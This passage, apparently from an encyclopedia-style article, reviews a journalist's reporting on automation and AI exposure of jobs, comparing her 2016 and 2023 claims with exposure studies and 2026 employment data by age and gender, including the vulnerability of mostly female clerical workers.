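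The claim that automation has cost more jobs than trade over the long run is still defensible. Evidence from the steel industry supports it, as does the judgment of Katz and Autor. Marketplace's *Automation is replacing more workers than outsourcing, study says* (2021) reported new research that also supports it. But Miller used the claim to answer voters who blamed trade for their losses, and many of them had good reason to blame it for losses after 2000.

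### From factories to offices

In August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Miller's article "In Reversal Because of A.I., Office Jobs Are Now More at Risk" argued that earlier automation had mainly hurt less educated workers, especially men in manufacturing, whereas large language models could do office work that requires education and creativity. The affected workers were more likely to be highly paid and slightly more likely to be women. In academic research, the economists Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller likewise note that earlier technology mostly affected middle- and low-skilled occupations, while exposure to AI appears to be concentrated in white-collar jobs.

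Exposure here means the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. In the studies Miller used, researchers took tasks from a Labor Department database and judged which ones a language model could handle. Researchers at OpenAI examined 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations and found that the models could do some of the tasks of 80 per cent of American workers. Other analyses suggested that the models could help significantly in a fifth to a quarter of occupations.

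None of this is a forecast of job losses. Pew Research Center's *Exposure of workers to AI* (2023), part of one of the studies Miller cited, found that more Americans worked in the least exposed jobs than in the most exposed, and it defined exposure to include activities that AI might either replace or aid. Miller's text distinguished between the two, quoting the OpenAI researchers' view that the models were, for now, likelier to assist workers than to replace them, but the phrase "at risk" in the headline did not. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative (2023), the article also considered whether AI might open opportunities to people with less formal education. Miller again quoted Autor, the initiative's co-director.

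The reversal also applied to Miller's earlier reporting. In the 2016 article, she noted that computers were learning some white-collar work, but she also cited a McKinsey finding that work requiring creativity, managing people or caregiving was least at risk. In 2023 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson told her that he had believed much the same about creative work and that AI had surprised him.

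By late 2026 there was enough employment data to test the newer claim, and the results were mixed, with young office workers so far appearing more at risk than office workers in general. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, reported that since late 2022 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had shrunk by 4.5 per cent a year for women and 2.5 per cent for men, while overall US employment growth stayed healthy. The figures come from payroll records that Brynjolfsson's laboratory at Stanford analyses with the payroll company ADP. Results were better for workers of all ages. Smith (2026), in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, a Pew analysis, compared 2017–19 with the period since January 2023 and estimated that employment grew by 9.3 per cent in occupations with an exposure score of 3.5 and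 fell by about 2.6 per cent in those with a score of zero. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reported in February that finance, information and professional services had cut jobs on net over three years, but that decline began long before AI threatened widespread losses.

Miller's remark about women has proved more important than her word "slightly" implied. In Pew's high-exposure occupations, men's employment grew by 17.8 per cent and women's by 0.5. Payroll records for young workers make the difference harder to explain. Lichtenberg reported that young women's employment did worse than young men's at every level of exposure, by 2 points a year in the most exposed jobs and 1.4 in the least. The researchers concluded that AI did not affect women differently within an occupation, but that more women worked in exposed occupations, 43.8 per cent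 against 32.4 per cent of men. Pew covered a longer period and included older workers, which may be why the gap between men and women widened with exposure in its data but barely did in the payroll records.

Clerical workers fit the 2023 article least well. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre estimated how easily people in more than 350 occupations could find other good jobs, given their education, savings, age and local job market. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *See which jobs are most threatened by AI* reports that web designers and secretaries both scored high on exposure, but only the secretaries were likely to struggle afterwards. Secretaries were among 6.1 million mostly clerical and administrative workers with high exposure and the least ability to adapt, about 86 per cent of whom were women. They are office workers, as Miller's headline predicted, but not the highly paid professionals she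 described as most likely to be affected. Manning and Aguirre cautioned that it is hard to estimate anyone's chances of finding new work, but economists told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in June that public debate had focused too much on software engineers, lawyers and consultants and too little on back-office jobs.
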